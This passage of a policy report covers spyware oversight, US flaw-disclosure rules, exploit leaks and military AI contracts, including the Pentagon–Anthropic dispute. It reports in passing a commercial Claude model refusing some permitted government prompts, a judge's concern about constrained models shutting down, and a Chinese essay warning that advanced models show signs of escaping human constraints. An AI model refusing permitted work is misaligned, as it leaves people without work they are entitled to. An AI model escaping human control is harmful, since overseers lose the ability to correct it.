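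The technical demands would have more effect if buyers insisted on them. A kill switch would have stopped Russia from using Cellebrite's old equipment, provided the equipment had to connect to the company to keep working. Monitoring by the seller would let Paragon see how customers use its spyware, but only if they accepted it. Some of the governments that endorsed the guidelines are customers of the industry, so they could require both in their contracts without waiting for a treaty.

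### The cases nobody finds

Most documented abuses involve people who had a phone to hand over, knew where to take it and were free to do so. The Russian authorities extracted Pivovarov's data in June 2021, but he remained in prison until a prisoner exchange in August 2024 and met Citizen Lab's researchers only in the autumn of 2025, at a conference in Berlin. If he had stayed in prison, there would probably have been no forensic confirmation.

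The number of known cases therefore depends on both how often governments abuse spyware and how likely people are to find out. Suppose that agencies in an open country misuse it against 50 people and investigators find 20 of them, while agencies in a closed country misuse it against 500 and investigators find 10. The open country would appear twice as bad, although the closed country had ten times as many victims.

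Warnings from Apple and WhatsApp reduce this bias, because the companies can detect attacks on users in countries where no journalist could investigate. They don't remove it, since a warned user may be too frightened to go public or have no one nearby who can examine the phone. The counts also exclude people whose phones the police seize. A government that can arrest a critic at an airport needs Pegasus less than one that must spy on an opposition leader secretly.

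Even in open countries, the known cases are only a minimum. Third Way makes this point about the United States, where nobody collects reports of foreign spyware attacks in one place. The confirmed hacks in Greece, Italy, Spain and Poland are solid evidence that checks can fail, but they don't establish that accountable states behave as badly as others, because abuse elsewhere may have gone undiscovered.

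Cases where the checks worked are even harder to find. When a judge refuses a request or an agency's lawyer stops an operation, Citizen Lab has no infected phone to examine. Only records of refused requests could show how often that happens, and intelligence services usually keep those records secret.

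## How state hacking tools reached other hands

Intelligence agencies also write their own hacking tools. When a US agency finds a zero-day, a software flaw unknown to the software's maker, it can tell the maker so the flaw can be fixed, or keep the flaw secret and use it to break into devices. In 2010 the government set up the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to make that choice, and this check on the agencies has left a small public record. Agencies build exploits from the flaws they keep secret, and some exploits have ended up with foreign spies and criminals.

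### How the US government decides which flaws to keep

A U.S. agency that finds a security flaw describes it to a secretariat and recommends disclosing it or keeping it secret. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other members of a review board, which include the National Security Agency (NSA), which runs most American electronic spying, the CIA, the military's Cyber Command, and the departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Energy and State. Members have five days to explain how disclosure or secrecy would affect their operations, and they vote if they cannot agree. The hacking newsletter Zero Day describes these steps in *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report*.

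If the board decides to disclose a flaw, the agency must do so within seven business days. If the board keeps the flaw secret, it reviews that decision every year, or within one business day if the government learns that criminals or foreign adversaries are exploiting the flaw. The board can also choose a middle option, such as warning only selected organisations or limiting how agencies use the flaw.

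Members weigh the value of the flaw for spying, policing and military operations against the danger to infrastructure and the public. The 2017 charter favours disclosure unless there is a "demonstrable, overriding interest" in using the flaw. Katie Moussouris, who once led security strategy at Microsoft, doubts that anyone can weigh these reliably. Even a software company struggles to find out how many medical devices or cash machines contain its code.

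The process has two large exemptions. Agencies need not submit flaws they bought under a non-disclosure agreement or received from a foreign government under a memo of understanding. Sellers want non-disclosure agreements when they plan to sell the same flaw to other customers, so the first exemption covers flaws that several buyers may already hold. The board also decides only whether to keep a flaw, not how well an agency or contractor guards the exploit it then builds.

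The process barely operated in its first years. Michael Daniel, President Obama's cybersecurity adviser, told Zero Day that between 2010 and 2013 only the NSA was reviewing flaws, and only its own. Congress has written only one part of the process into law, a duty to report to the intelligence committees, so a president can change the rest.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for Microsoft Windows. The Washington Post reported in May 2017 that the agency had used it for more than five years. If so, the NSA began using it around 2011 or 2012, when no other agency was reviewing its decisions. Nobody outside the government knows whether the full board ever considered the flaw.

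In 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA hacking tools (Dark Reading, *White House Releases New Charter for Using, Disclosing Security Vulnerabilities*, 2017). Nobody has publicly established who they were or how they got the tools. According to the Post, once the NSA knew it had lost the EternalBlue exploit, it warned Microsoft about the flaw that EternalBlue used. Microsoft released a patch on 14 March 2017, and the Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April.

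On 12 May 2017 WannaCry, a program that locks a computer's files and demands payment, used EternalBlue to spread from machine to machine. Europol, the EU's police agency, counted about 200,000 victims in at least 150 countries. The British health department later put the cost to the National Health Service in England at £92 million. In December 2017 the White House blamed North Korea.

NotPetya followed on 27 June. It also demanded payment, but its real effect was to destroy data. It began in Ukraine, through an update to accounting software, then crippled companies around the world. In February 2018 the British and American governments blamed the Russian military. Tom Bossert, a former White House homeland security adviser, later confirmed to WIRED an official estimate of more than $10 billion in damage.

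Not all of that damage was due to the leak. NotPetya also spread by stealing passwords, and many victims had not installed Microsoft's patch, which had been available for more than three months before the attack. The $10 billion is therefore an upper limit on the harm that EternalBlue added through NotPetya. Earlier disclosure would have given users years to update instead of weeks, although some would still have been running unpatched computers in 2017.

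The leak led to a stronger check. The Washington Times (2017) reported that the White House published the new VEP charter in November 2017, amid concern that it had lost control of classified tools that attackers then used on a large scale.

### Contractors and former staff

Trenchant, a division of the American defence contractor L3Harris, makes exploits for the US government and select allies. Its general manager, Peter Williams, had previously worked for the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's counterpart to the NSA. Over three years he stole eight exploit components and sold them to a Russian broker under written contracts that included payment for follow-up support. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, the sales were worth up to $4 million in cryptocurrency and his employer lost $35 million. Williams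 blamed depression, burnout and money problems, according to Zero Day's *The Sad Decline of Trenchant Exec Who Had Everything*.

Williams, the thief, was partly responsible for internal discipline at Trenchant. He reportedly accused one of the company's developers of leaking exploits for the Chrome browser and fired him, according to SecurityWeek. Williams was convicted only after an FBI investigation, and a judge sentenced him in February 2026.

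The broker, Operation Zero, advertises that it resells exploits to customers who include the Russian government. It sold the stolen tools to "at least one unauthorized user", according to the US Treasury statement quoted in MeriTalk's *Treasury Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. The United States sanctioned the broker on the day of the sentencing. These were the first sanctions under a 2023 law on the theft of American trade secrets, according to Baker McKenzie's *US Sanctions Russian Zero Day Exploit Broker for Theft of Trade Secrets* (2026). They may deter some of the broker's foreign suppliers, but they can't recover the stolen code.

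Former staff can also take their skills abroad without copying anything. Sexton (2023), in *Unregulated Spyware's Threat to National Security*, describes CyberPoint, an American company staffed mostly by former NSA hackers that worked for the United Arab Emirates, apparently with the State Department's permission. Its staff hacked Sheikha Moza bint Nasser, the mother of Qatar's ruler, and so in 2015 they collected her correspondence with Michelle Obama's office about the First Lady's upcoming visit to Qatar.

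That convinced at least one former NSA analyst on the team that the job no longer had anything to do with national security. He had brought his norms from the agency, which is some evidence that people can keep their professional restraint after they leave the institution that taught it. But the Emirates did not depend on him. DarkMatter, a local firm, took over CyberPoint's contract.

The legal response was slow. An FBI investigation ended in deferred prosecution agreements with three American contractors, which let them avoid trial if they met agreed conditions. Congress then barred intelligence staff from doing such work for foreign governments for 30 months after they leave. Sexton points out that hacking tools "rust". A program that broke into a phone in 2020 would probably fail on the same phone, fully updated, in 2023. The ban therefore lasts about as long as many exploits keep working,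 but someone who can find new flaws is still valuable to a foreign government after 30 months.

### The iPhone kits

In 2025 one set of iPhone exploits turned up with three different users. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) dates the first sighting to February, when a customer of an unnamed surveillance company was using parts of it against selected targets. In the summer a group that Google suspects of spying for Russia hid the same code on Ukrainian websites. By the end of the year criminals operating from China had put the complete kit of 23 exploits on many fake finance sites to steal cryptocurrency. Google does not name the builder and says it is "unclear" how the kit passed between the three, though it suspects a market in second-hand exploits.

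iVerify's *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) goes further and concludes that the United States very likely built the kit, which someone then leaked or stole and resold. iVerify sells phone security software and benefits from alarm about such kits, but it has some evidence. The notes in the code are in native-level English. Parts of Coruna also appeared in Triangulation, a 2023 spying campaign against iPhones that Russian officials blamed on the NSA. Rocky Cole, iVerify's co-founder, called an American origin "a good bet, though certainly not a sure bet" in Nextgov's *Potential US-built hacking tools obtained by foreign spies and cybercriminals, research says* (2026).

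Kaspersky (2026), the Russian security company whose own employees were among Triangulation's targets, compared the code of Coruna and Triangulation. It concluded that Coruna is an updated version of the Triangulation framework and that the same author wrote both sets of exploits for the core of the iPhone's operating system. The updates cover Apple products released in late 2023, so the developer kept working after Kaspersky exposed Triangulation that June. The comparison doesn't identify the developer, and the Justice Department's account of the Williams case doesn't mention Coruna. If the surveillance company wrote the kit itself, this is a failure of the commercial spyware trade and not of a government agency.

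Another kit, DarkSword, became public even faster. Researchers disclosed it in March 2026, and within a week a newer version was on the code-sharing site GitHub, where any criminal could adapt it. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *An Instagram ad was all it took* that one phone was attacked when an advertisement loaded while its owner was scrolling. Another operation bought an expired web domain that online shops were still loading code from, and used it to send some of their customers to a page that attacked vulnerable iPhones. The wider network behind it reached sites with an estimated 135 million visits a month. In *MoldyRoost*, Roshan and Stein (2026) linked more than 480 advertising domains to a separate operation that used kits from both families and targeted over 47 countries.

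These figures count opportunities for attack, not victims, and the kits work only on phones with older software. In January 2024, more than a year before Google first saw Coruna, Apple had fixed one of the most important flaws the kit exploits. Criminals now account for most of the iPhone spyware found in one security report, according to AppleInsider's *Malicious ads can infect vulnerable iPhones without a single tap* (2026). This is partly to be expected even if governments have not reduced their use of spyware at all, because criminals attack anyone they can reach, while spies choose their targets.

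### Theft is not displacement

The NSA built EternalBlue for its own use, and it leaked. Trenchant built hacking tools for approved customers, and some were stolen. Neither case began with a refusal, so neither is a case of displacement, and the formula for a refusal, H − pS, doesn't apply. The risk depends on how likely a tool is to leak or be stolen while it still works, and how much harm it then does.

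If an agency had a 2 per cent chance each year of losing an exploit that stays useful for seven years, its chance of losing the exploit in that time would be about 13 per cent. These numbers are invented, but the real risk is easy to underestimate because thieves take many tools at once. Williams took eight, and the Shadow Brokers had a whole collection. An agency may go for years without any loss and then lose much of its stock, so a long quiet period is weak evidence that its tools are safe.

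The two routes call for opposite responses. If displacement is the problem, a careful supplier may do less harm by selling with conditions than by refusing. A careful institution lowers the risk of theft by building fewer tools, giving fewer people access to them and disclosing more flaws. Officials who argue that a rival will build a capability anyway should also consider that the rival may get it sooner by stealing theirs. An AI company that keeps its model on its own servers faces the same risk, because an employee could copy the files containing the model's weights.

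Legal review does little to prevent this, because a lawyer can confirm that an agency may lawfully use an exploit against a foreign target without knowing that a manager is selling it. Williams got away with selling exploits for about three years, even though his industry had security clearances, contracts and the threat of prison.

### Flaws repaired and tools that stayed secret

Most government exploits never appear in the news, so a list of famous leaks exaggerates how often agencies lose them. Zero Day cites a 2017 RAND study of flaws that a private seller had offered to the US government. The flaws generally lasted seven years or more before someone reported them or a new version of the software happened to remove them. Some exploits that seem to have stayed secret may also have been stolen quietly, since few people would know about the Trenchant thefts without the prosecution.

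The government also discloses flaws. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix* records 39 disclosures in the 2023 fiscal year, of which 29 were new submissions and ten were flaws that the board had kept in earlier years. Officials have long claimed that they disclose more than 90 per cent of the flaws they review. At that rate, agencies would have kept at most about three new flaws that year while releasing ten old ones. Either the stock of kept flaws was shrinking fast, or the board had kept more in earlier years than the claim implies. The appendix doesn't show which, because it omits the numbers reviewed and kept. The intelligence agencies also don't track how many of the 39 flaws were repaired.

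Disclosure is unusual among internal checks because it also affects actors who have no checks themselves. Russia's intelligence services lose nothing when the NSA's lawyers forbid an operation. But once the NSA reports a flaw and users install the repair, the flaw is useless to the Russians and to any criminals who had found it or would have stolen it. The value of disclosure depends partly on the collision rate, the likelihood that others discover the same flaw at about the same time. If collisions are rare, disclosure mostly protects against theft, but if they are common, it also disables tools that rivals already have.

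AI is likely to make collisions more common, since many parties can run similar models over the same code. A flaw that other groups are about to find has little value as a secret, so an agency gives up less by reporting it. Daniel (2026), in *After the Flood*, argues that the large number of flaws AI will find requires changes to the process he once oversaw. In July 2026 the US government launched Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse through which agencies, infrastructure companies and open-source developers share flaws that AI has found, according to Inside Privacy's *White House Launches Gold Eagle AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026).

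## Military AI policies, contracts and court rulings

No treaty deals specifically with military AI. Governments have written directives for their own forces, endorsed non-binding declarations, and signed mostly secret contracts with AI companies. In 2026, a dispute over one of those contracts reached two American courts. The emails and sworn statements filed there reveal more about how limits on military AI work than any published policy does.

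### The American directive and the 2026 AI strategy

The Pentagon's main rule on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, first issued in 2012. The version known to be in force, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), does not ban such weapons but requires that their design let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most of these weapons before development and again before units receive them. Some systems are exempt from this approval, such as operator-supervised ones that defend ships against incoming missiles, and the deputy secretary of defense can waive it when the military need is urgent.

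A president or defense secretary can rewrite the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons without a vote in Congress. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems*, the secretary must tell the defense committees about any change within 30 days and explain it. Until 2029 he must also report to them every year on the lethal autonomous weapons that the United States has approved and deployed. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) describes the department as "largely unforthcoming" about how it applies the directive, so the public doesn't know whether the senior reviewers have ever turned a weapon down.

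On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed NSPM-11, a memorandum that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews of it, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. One of the memorandum's aims, as quoted by Senator Gallego's office, was to "eliminate unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". A week later, Gallego (2026) wrote to Hegseth to ask how the department would reduce the risks to troops and allies if the revision shortened testing or limited human judgement. The deadline passed on 3 September, and the Pentagon does not seem to have published a new version.

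The directive's definitions determine which systems need senior approval, and analysts disagree about them. CSIS wants to treat the whole chain of software that leads to a strike as a weapon system, which would probably bring targeting platforms like Maven under stricter rules. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* proposes only tightening the existing terms, which people routinely confuse.

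The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 affects far more systems than the directive does. Defense One (2026) reports that it orders officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services. The strategy's section on responsible AI is titled "Out with Utopian Idealism, In with Hard-Nosed Realism" and bars models with ideological "tuning". The "any lawful use" language does little to limit autonomous weapons, because no American statute bans them and the department can change its own directive. A Senate committee approved rules on AI and autonomous weapons in the summer, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026), but they cannot take effect unless both chambers pass them.

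### What other governments have promised

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the allies to six principles, which include obeying the law and being able to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways, but the alliance cannot punish members that ignore them. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 carries heavy fines but exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. In United Nations talks, France and Germany have backed a "two-tier" approach, which would ban weapons that operate wholly outside human control and regulate the rest.

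Russia opposes a new treaty on autonomous weapons and argues that existing law is enough. China said in 2018 that it wanted to ban the use of fully autonomous lethal weapons, but it defined them narrowly, as weapons that kill indiscriminately and that nobody can stop once they start. Few armies would want such a weapon. China's promise is shallow in the sense Downs and colleagues use, because China would give up almost nothing by keeping it. The Congressional Research Service (2026) notes that governments still have no agreed definition of a lethal autonomous weapon, so two states can support a "ban" and mean different things.

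The United States used to lead on voluntary commitments. In 2023 it launched a Political Declaration on the responsible military use of AI, which 58 states had endorsed by late 2024, though China and Russia had not. The United States also backed the texts of the first two international summits on responsible military AI, in 2023 and 2024, while China backed only the first. At the third summit, in February 2026, the United States and China both declined to sign.

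American votes at the UN changed in the same way. In December 2024 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons by 166 votes to 3, with only Belarus, North Korea and Russia against. When a committee of the Assembly voted on the next resolution in November 2025, 156 states supported it and five opposed it, including the United States and Russia. Governments can easily sign or abandon such texts. But the American vote changed in the same year that the Pentagon cut its civilian-harm programme, which suggests that it reflected a real change of policy.

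### How many states review their weapons

Nobody keeps an official count of the states that conduct weapons reviews. Legal scholars have usually put the number known to have a formal procedure at around twenty or fewer, although more than 170 states have joined Additional Protocol I and so must conduct these reviews under Article 36. The true number could be higher, since a state may review its weapons without announcing it, or lower, if some procedures are not used. Goussac and Liivoja, writing for the Lieber Institute, found little published state practice and relied partly on what governments had told a UN expert group.

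The duty to review new weapons under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I binds China and Russia, which have joined the protocol, but not Israel or the United States, which have not. Some scholars, including Assaad and Dorsey in *Designing Lawful Military AI* (2025), argue that the duty has become customary law and binds every state.

The Political Declaration and the 2024 summit text call for legal reviews of military AI. Goussac and Liivoja think rival states could build confidence by being open about how they conduct their reviews, even if they keep the results secret. Rivals would have to take these disclosures on trust, because states have no agreed way to verify each other's military AI.

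### Could Lavender have passed a review?

Israel's war in Gaza is the best-known case of AI targeting by an army with many military lawyers. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published an investigation based on interviews with six intelligence officers. The officers said a system called Lavender rated how likely people in Gaza were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one stage had marked as many as 37,000 people. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name, mainly to check that the target was a man, although they knew the system was wrong about one time in ten. They also said the army at times allowed 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant. Another system, Gospel, recommended buildings and other structures to strike.

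The Israeli military disputes this. It denied using AI to identify militants or to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence sources. It said its analysts must examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the legal definition. In 2023, it described Gospel on its website as a tool that makes recommendations for a human analyst to check. In both accounts, therefore, a person approves every target, but the accounts differ over how much that person checked. The officers spoke anonymously, and the military has not published records that would show how long its analysts took.

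Assaad and Dorsey argue that Lavender and Gospel could in principle pass a weapons review. Reviewers ask whether the law would prohibit a weapon in its normal use, and software that ranks names or buildings can be lawful if analysts check its output and cancel doubtful strikes. On this view, the harm came from how the army used the systems in targeting, especially their speed and scale.

The officers' figures support the argument. At 20 seconds a name, one analyst could approve 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or five working weeks. At an hour a name, the same list would take about 18 working years. The software is the same in both cases, and a reviewer who examined it before the war would have had no reason to reject it. The time allowed for each name and the number of civilians a strike may kill are matters for commanders, rules of engagement and legal advice on targeting.

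Weapons reviews could still restrain AI, since a review can approve a system on conditions. Goussac and Liivoja recommend that reviewers examine what a capability does without arguing over whether it counts as a weapon. A review of Lavender might have required a minimum check by an analyst, or banned the use of its ratings without a second source. Such conditions would work only if somebody enforced them during the war.

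A system's use can also drift from what reviewers approved. Assaad and Dorsey's example of this "intention creep" is Project Maven, the forerunner of the Maven Smart System. Project Maven began as a tool for analysing video and became a targeting tool after operators experimented with it. Assaad and Dorsey argue that such a change should trigger a new review.

### Anthropic's two limits

If an army's review approves a system, the supplier may still restrict how the army uses it. Anthropic tried this with Claude, and most of what is public about the attempt comes from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from 2025 they had a special version with fewer restrictions. The terms allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations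 but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

Those two limits existed only in the contract. Anthropic could not see how the Pentagon used the model and had no technical means of blocking a use. The Pentagon did not treat the limits as a security problem at the time. It gave the company a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 it signed an agreement with the company worth up to $200 million.

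In the autumn of 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace all its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". The company dropped most of them but kept the two on autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous warfare, where a mistake could be grave. On surveillance, the company argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. Amodei also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

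Michael later said that Anthropic's leaders had offered at a meeting on 4 December to let the department call them in real time to ask for an exception to a limit. The company may have meant this as flexibility, but the Pentagon saw it as a private firm approving military operations.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth met Amodei. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" and Claude's capabilities "exquisite", but said the department had plenty of other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would either designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers whose products an adversary might sabotage, or use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. These threats were hard to reconcile, since the first implied that the company was a danger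 and the second that it was indispensable.

Amodei refused on 26 February. The next day Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, giving the Pentagon up to six months to phase them out. Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. Anthropic received the formal notice on 4 March. That morning Michael emailed Amodei about the latest contract draft and wrote that they were "very close".

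### Two designations and two courts

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two statutes, as the company explained in its appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026), so it had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked one designation on 26 March. The appeals court in Washington refused on 8 April to suspend the other. It weighed the financial harm to one company against judges managing the military's access to AI "during an active military conflict", according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* (Miller, 2026) reported that the Pentagon reaffirmed the designation in June.

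Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims on 27 August. She found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing the company for its public criticism, and had denied it a fair process. The government's whole explanation was a four-page memo by Michael, who had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. The evidence showed that once the Pentagon has a copy of the model, Anthropic cannot change it, switch it off or read the department's prompts. By the time of the ruling, the government had largely dropped that argument and relied on a loss of "trust". It was also discussing work with Anthropic on a newer model, Mythos, which news reports said the National Security Agency had begun to use.

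Lin accepted that the Pentagon may choose its AI supplier but objected to the punishment that followed. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to the administration, thought she had given the military's needs too little weight. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), it argued that a company may decline the government's business but should not keep control over lawful military uses of a system that missions depend on. This is a serious argument about democratic authority, since voters elect the president but not a company's board. However, it justifies ending the contract more easily than barring contractors from all dealings with the firm.

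On 25 September the appeals court in Washington upheld the Pentagon's parallel designation of Anthropic by two votes to one. The majority thought it reasonable for the Pentagon to act after Anthropic refused the two uses, and rejected the claim of retaliation, according to *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026), a Reuters report in Defense News. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect of overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

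The rulings conflict less on the technology than they seem to. Lin found that Anthropic can't intervene in a deployed model, while Katsas worried that a model's constraints could make it stop working. A model can refuse a task without anyone intervening. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the government to fix the problem. The Pentagon could look for such refusals when it tests a model before use. The courts differed over how much deference the Pentagon's fears deserve.

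On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling puts American companies at risk of punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would agree. Morse based this on three major cases since 2018 in which the full court reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive. For now, only one of the two designations remains in effect.

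Employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google filed a brief in their personal capacities supporting the company in the case. Former service secretaries and retired senior officers also filed in support of Anthropic.

### Terms that other developers accepted

OpenAI announced its own Pentagon agreement on 27 February, the day Anthropic's deadline expired. OpenAI (2026) listed three limits: no mass domestic surveillance, no directing of autonomous weapons, and no high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scores. It said its agreement had more safeguards than any earlier one for classified work, including Anthropic's. Amodei called the arrangement "safety theater" in an internal memo that leaked.

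Part of OpenAI's claim is plausible. According to OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War*, its models run only in the cloud, not on devices such as drones, with safety software that OpenAI operates and updates. A provider that hosts its model has a chance to notice forbidden uses, a chance Anthropic never had. But the contract allows "all lawful purposes", subject to law, operational requirements and established safety protocols. If those protocols include the Pentagon's own policies, the contract's limits could loosen when the Pentagon rewrites those policies, as it is now doing with Directive 3000.09. The Intercept (2026) noted that OpenAI had offered the public no proof that its limits would hold.

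Google's agreement permits "any lawful government purpose", according to a Reuters report in Hiru News' *Pentagon reaches agreements with leading AI companies*. On 1 May the Pentagon announced deals with SpaceX (which now owns xAI), OpenAI, Google, Nvidia, Reflection, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services for "lawful operational use" on classified networks. DW reported that the Pentagon left out Anthropic because of the dispute. Oracle later appeared on the list as an eighth company. In July Senator Warren's office (2026) complained that the Pentagon had released "no meaningful information" about the contractual safeguards.

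| Supplier | Publicly known limits | Can the supplier enforce them? |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, until February 2026 | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | By contract only, with no view of how the Pentagon used the model |
| OpenAI | No mass domestic surveillance, directing of autonomous weapons or high-stakes automated decisions | OpenAI says yes, through software it runs itself |
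| Google | "Any lawful government purpose" | Not public |
| Other companies in the May 2026 deals | "Lawful operational use" | Not public |

Anthropic's refusal caused the Pentagon little delay in general military work, since another supplier had signed by the evening of the deadline. Using several companies also keeps the department from depending on one of them, a point in the Pentagon's announcement that *Drawing the Line* (2026), a Chinese commentary from Fudan University, highlighted.

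OpenAI says it also forbids the two uses that Anthropic refused. If its software works as described, Anthropic's limits still apply under OpenAI's contract. If Google or another supplier sets no such limits, the Pentagon could turn to that supplier instead. Nobody has published evidence that the Pentagon has used any company's model for either purpose, or that it had planned to use Claude for them. The designation may matter more in the long run than the change of supplier, because companies now know that the government may try to drive them out of the defence market if they write conditions into their contracts.

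### Restraint in China

No Chinese AI company has challenged its government in court over military use, and China's courts answer to the Communist Party, so no comparable record exists for the Chinese army. Most of the evidence is what Chinese officers and officials write.

Some Chinese military writing on AI is cautious. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology reviewed 59 Chinese-language journal articles by military officers, defence engineers and academics. Many of the writers doubted that AI was reliable or explainable enough for combat, and worried about poor data, weak sensors and networks, and cyberattacks. Contributors to such journals have reason to stress shortcomings, since doing so is a way to ask for more money. They worry mostly that AI systems will fail the Chinese army, and progress in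 AI could remove those worries.

Party control may last longer as a restraint. China's army belongs to the Communist Party. The Party's Central Military Commission, chaired by Xi Jinping, commands the army, and political commissars share authority with unit commanders. Party leaders' interest in keeping this control gives them good reason to stop software from deciding when to open fire, but little reason to care how carefully analysts check foreign targets.

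In November 2026 an essay in Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's main theory journal, warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that an explosive growth in machine intelligence could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called it the strongest language on that danger to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The essay is good evidence of what the Party is willing to have its officials read, but it gives the army no rule about targeting.

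The Trump–Xi talks in Shenzhen that month produced fewer written commitments than the announcements suggested. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two sides had promised to keep humans involved in military decisions, but Voice of America found no such promise in the written statements released afterwards. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails" and gave no details. China, in its account, called for keeping AI "always under human control", which is broader and doesn't mention the military. After Joe Biden and Xi met in November 2024, both governments published accounts saying that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That commitment was narrower, but either government can cite it because both put it in writing.

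### Did rivals' lack of limits justify looser American rules?

According to the race argument, a careful state drops its checks because its rivals have none. Two American strategies give similar reasons, but these concern how fast rivals are moving rather than whether they review their weapons. The January 2026 strategy calls AI adoption "a race" and says that the military must build on its lead over its adversaries, as quoted in GovCIO Media's *Hegseth Unveils 'Wartime Footing' for Military AI in Strategy Document*. The Department of the Air Force's *DAF AI Strategy* cites adversaries who are "investing heavily" to erode the American advantage.

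The government's public argument against Anthropic was about who should make military decisions. Hegseth accused the company of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Michael's memo, as Lin summarised it, dealt with the company's conduct and the risk that it might tamper with its model. NSPM-11 cited the pace of change in AI as the reason for the new directive.

A Chinese commitment to legal review might persuade American officials to tighten their rules again if they had loosened them because China had no comparable ones. It would probably make little difference if they loosened them to go faster or to keep companies out of military decisions. Officials may also have unwritten reasons. Hegseth's remark about other suppliers became public only because Anthropic sued and its head of policy described the meeting under oath.

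## Open-weight models and use without the developer's checks

Anthropic and the Pentagon could argue over two limits on Claude because the company had written them into a contract. An army that downloads an open-weight model signs no contract with the developer, and the developer may never learn that the army has it.

### What a developer gives up on release

A company that hosts a model can train it to refuse certain requests, screen prompts and answers with separate software, watch accounts for misuse, ban customers and withdraw the model. All of these except the trained refusals depend on controlling access. A developer that releases the weights permanently loses the measures that depend on access, according to *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK government's AI Security Institute in July 2026. People who hold the weights can often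 remove the trained refusals too.

A licence still applies after a developer releases a model's weights. TechInformed reported that Moonshot AI, the Beijing company behind the Kimi models, published the weights of Kimi K3 under a custom licence. A developer can enforce such terms against a company that has an address and assets, but it has little hope of enforcing them against a foreign military unit or a criminal it can't identify.

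Some choices a developer makes before release last longer, such as leaving dangerous material out of the training data. In October 2026 AISI reported that this worked as a safeguard in open-weight protein models, but that it might not hold if users trained the models further. Hacking is probably harder to prevent this way, because a model that writes good software has to know how software breaks.

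A developer can also delay releasing a model's weights. In August, the Chinese developer Z.ai warned that its new model, GLM-5.3, was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. It held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

Once a developer releases a model's weights, restraint depends on the institution using the model. This can be an improvement for a careful army, which can test its own copy for as long as it likes without waiting for a company's data, and can count on the model staying the same after approval. A less careful army can use the same model, and no supplier can see what it does with it.

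### The Chinese military's interest

In 2024 researchers at institutes linked to the Chinese army adapted Llama, an open-weight model from the American company Meta, into a military intelligence tool called ChatBIT. Meta's terms banned military use and espionage. When Reuters reported this in November, Meta called the use unauthorised but could not take the model back. That month Meta also changed its policy to let American security agencies and their contractors use Llama. The ban had restrained the Americans, who needed Meta's permission, more than the Chinese researchers, who ignored it.

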